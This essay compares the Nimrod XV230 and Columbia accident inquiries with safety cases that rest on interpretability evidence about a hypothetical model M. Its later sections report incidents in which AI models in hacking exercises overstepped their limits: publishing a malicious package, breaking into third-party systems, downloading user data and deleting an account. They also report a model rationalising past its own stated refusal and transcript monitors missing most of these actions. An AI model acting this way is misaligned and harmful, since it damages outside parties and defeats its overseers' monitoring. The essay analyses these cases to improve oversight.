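Nimrod XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner and had served with the Royal Air Force since 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in flight, and soon afterwards the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

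Fuel had touched a pipe carrying air at about 400°C. Engineers had created this danger in three steps. They fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the fuel most likely overflowed through a valve just ahead of the bay that contained the duct.

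In that scenario the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the danger came from how close together they were. Auditors could miss a similar danger in M if they cleared its features one at a time, because features that are harmless separately might cause harm in combination.

### Three organisations and one unread report

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

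Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations in *The Nimrod Review* (2009; summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. The company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not reveal how much was unfinished.

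The project team put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

The second and third organisations mostly trusted the first, so the three checks were not independent. The same could happen with M if the developer's safety team, its board and an outside reviewer all accepted one set of feature labels that none of them had tested.

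A wrong rating can also prevent the follow-up work that would have exposed it. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. M's attribution threshold carries a similar risk. If the auditors look closely only at actions with high "deception" scores, they will never examine an action that the method has scored too low.

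### Claims that did not match the aircraft

Several statements in the Nimrod safety case were false. The first two columns below come from the Military Aviation Authority, and the third gives a comparable error that M's developer could make.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft | Comparable error for M |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the bay | The bay had no such equipment | Citing a monitor that doesn't cover all of M's uses |
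| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight | Auditing short conversations when customers run M for hours |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | Some insulation was missing or in poor condition | Using an autoencoder trained on an earlier version of M |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 | Assuming a miss rate without checking it against known faults |

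The leak estimate was far too optimistic. If it applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop. If it applied to each coupling separately, the gap between the estimate and the actual leaks would be smaller, but by 2006 the aircraft on operations were leaking about once a fortnight.

People who flew or repaired Nimrods would probably have spotted most of these errors. None of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

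M's developer could correct some errors in the same way, because the engineers who run M know which monitors are switched on and how long customers' sessions last. Wrong labels on M's features can't be caught this way, because nobody can see the mistake by looking at the feature, the way a mechanic could open the bay and see that it had no fire extinguisher.

### Thirty years without this accident

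Haddon-Cave concluded that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined its safety case. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork.

A record like that is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there was a 2% chance each year of losing a Nimrod to a fire of this kind. The fleet would still have had a good chance of avoiding one for 30 years:

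$$0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$$

Thirty years without such a fire would therefore favour a negligible risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. The refuelling equipment that probably supplied the fuel had been permanent only since about 1989. The 16 years from then until 2005 give a ratio of about 1.4.

There had also been warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, and in November 2004 a duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call". He uses the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a recurring fault because nothing terrible has come of it.

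M's developer would have even less reason to rely on a good record, because most of the record would come from earlier models. The auditors could also get used to dismissing warnings. A "deception" feature will often be active because someone in the text is lying, so they will usually be right to dismiss it.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He wanted the armed forces to write them instead of paying contractors, and to give maintainers and operators a major part in the work. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors.

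The advice to write safety cases in-house is awkward to apply to AI. For the Nimrod, it meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the people who would fly in the aircraft. A frontier developer is the manufacturer, so an in-house case would be written by the people who know M best but also want to release it. Haddon-Cave's separate principle of independence, which covers auditing and regulation, seems more important for AI.

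Haddon-Cave was also wary of diagrams. He had seen drawings in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned that people find "false comfort in complexity". He recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that lists seven traps, including the "illusion of pictures", in which colourful graphics make everyone overconfident. Heat maps and attribution graphs could easily have this effect.

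Another trap is the "approximation to the truth". Kelly's example is a box in a diagram with the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and a pointer to the hazard log as evidence. A reader who opens the log may find a much less tidy argument. M's safety case has the same structure, with the claim that no deception-related feature drove an action and a pointer to the audit record.

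Many of Haddon-Cave's criticisms had come up before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, which reported in 2001, examined how railway companies used safety cases. One witness said that having consultants write them was "completely ineffective". Another complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An outside reviewer of M could make the same mistake by confirming that the auditors had read all N transcripts but not testing whether the auditors' tools could detect deception.

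### A damage model used outside its range

A piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. NASA did not have a British-style safety case, but its engineers had to make a similar argument, that the shuttle could return safely. They relied partly on Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

Engineers had calibrated Crater on projectiles hundreds of times smaller by volume than the foam. Crater predicted serious damage, but engineers discounted this because the formula normally overestimated how deep small debris would go. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the foam had critically damaged the left wing and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging debris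 damage, according to Spaceflight Now's list of the findings.

An explanation method has the same problem if researchers validate it on small models with planted faults and then apply it to M. The problem may affect the method's warnings as seriously as its reassurances. NASA's engineers had a worrying result from a tool they had reason to doubt, as did the auditors who set aside their probes' warnings about Cedar.

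The analogy is imperfect because engineers could calculate how far the foam's volume was outside Crater's range, whereas researchers have no comparable scale for how far M is from the models on which they tested their tools.

The board also found that NASA had certified the shuttle's bolt catchers, which hold parts of the explosive bolts that release the boosters, by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical ones, without testing the hardware that flew. When the board had a few tested, they fell short of the required safety margin. This finding is an even closer match to M's case, since M's developer would be taking the same shortcut if it cited an earlier model's detection rate as though it applied to M.

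Foam had been a problem since the shuttle's first flight in 1981, when debris damage meant that more than 300 tiles had to be replaced. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said then that they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known to expect that debris. As the shuttle kept returning, the damage came to seem routine. Haddon-Cave later counted 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Columbia and Nimrod accidents, including cuts in resources and "success-engendered optimism".

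### How often safety cases fail

Inquiries study accidents, so they cannot show how often safety cases work. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. The taxonomy is good evidence that such arguments contain bad reasoning, and it gives reviewers a list of errors to look for. But it does not show how many of these fallacies led to an unsafe system.

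Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format is partly to blame. If a company asks its engineers to argue that a system is safe, they tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather they look for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry when he called safety cases "self-fulfilling" prophecies.

This is a serious objection, but engineers who believe their system is safe will be biased whether or not they write the argument down. A written claim at least gives a critic something specific to check. The claim about fire suppression on the Nimrod was easy to refute, but nobody tried. Asking reviewers to record defeaters is one remedy, provided someone rewards them for finding any.

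There is little direct evidence to settle the dispute. In an earlier paper, *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues propose first establishing what people need from a safety case, then working out how it is supposed to meet those needs, and only then measuring whether it does. Researchers could study explanation evidence this way. They could give reviewers safety cases for models with known faults, include explanations in half of the cases, and compare how many faulty models were approved with and without them. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog-breed classifiers was a small step in this direction.

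### Four incidents at Anthropic

The nearest thing to an accident inquiry for a frontier model is an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

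Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's, downloaded user data and deleted an account.

In the other two incidents, the model had lost contact with its assigned target. In one, an internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it recognised a real company. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work, and the model then broke into a third party's machine.

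Anthropic's first search missed the incident involving Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs with the help of AI agents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across other runs that also had internet access and found the Opus 4.6 incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

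Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but not a strong test. By the calculation used earlier for blind audits, it shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 47% ($0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$). Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the wider search, so it could have noticed if the search was missing them.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into somebody's computer during a test. Anthropic had not yet found the transcript when METR later counted the model's uneventful weeks of public use in its favour. The incident is a reason to ask how thoroughly a developer has searched for incidents before giving it credit for a clean record. It does not refute the claim that Opus 4.6 had no coherent harmful goal, because the model was still trying to complete its task.

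### A claim that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. The transcripts were accurate, so the defeater concerns the weak inference Anthropic drew from them about Claude's beliefs.

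Two experiments with Mythos 5 undercut that inference. In the first, researchers showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

In the second, the researchers reran the model from just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When an added line said outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to uploading the package, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model's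 stated belief therefore seems to have influenced its actions somewhat, but much less than its reasoning suggested.

### What the internal readings added

Anthropic also checked Mythos 5's activations for signs that the model doubted what it was writing. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When the model described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched control.

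The other tool was a natural language autoencoder. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that something was real. Anthropic does not report how often this would happen with a model that had no doubts, so the figure is hard to interpret. Some descriptions are also ambiguous. One mentioned "a real Stripe Checkout page", which might mean only that the payment page had loaded properly.

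The internal research model often said that it would not attack a real target and then continued with its task. In 10 of 210 such answers, the autoencoder's descriptions consistently suggested that the model was rationalising. For comparison, Anthropic examined answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalising.

This is the right kind of control, but it may have been very small. Of the 225 answers in which the model said it would not proceed, only 15 were outside those 210. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, they would have about a 48% chance of containing no rationalisation even if it was equally common in both groups ($(200/210)^{15} \approx 0.48$).

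Anthropic says the internal readings "weakly suggest" that the models' statements did not fully reflect their internal states, which seems fair. The experiments that changed the evidence shown to the model did more to overturn the July claim. Anthropic also does not describe using internal readings to find the incidents. As with Mythos Preview, explanations mostly added detail about misconduct that was already visible.

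### Failures before the incidents

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that misbehaviour this severe was possible. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The Nimrod safety case made a similar mistake about the hot duct, analysing conditions that differed from how the aircraft was actually used. An explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour in ordinary exercises would have had the same limitation.

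Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task, and another version without them. The second did slightly worse in alignment tests, which was a warning of sorts, but the difference was within the range the company had seen between earlier runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

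This somewhat resembles how NASA came to accept foam strikes, in that a small deterioration looked normal beside past results. The comparison is limited, because NASA had two decades of visible damage, while Anthropic had one small difference that could have been noise. M's auditors would face the same difficulty if they found slightly more "deception" activity than in the previous model, so they would need to decide beforehand how large an increase should delay the release.

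Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about convincing but unfaithful explanations applies here, although this explanation came from the model and not from a post-hoc method. M's developer could check for the same effect by having some reviewers judge M's actions before they see any feature labels.

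Anthropic, which had raised its rating of misalignment risk in August, considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. An inquiry can work closely with the organisation it investigates and still be independent. Haddon-Cave's team worked in Ministry of Defence offices with some of the ministry's own staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, did not doubt the team's independence, because the team named the people they considered incompetent.

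Haddon-Cave could establish as fact that the bay had no fire suppression and that the duct was hot throughout the flight. METR will have more trouble establishing what a model believes, because even Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief and about what the evidence for one showed.
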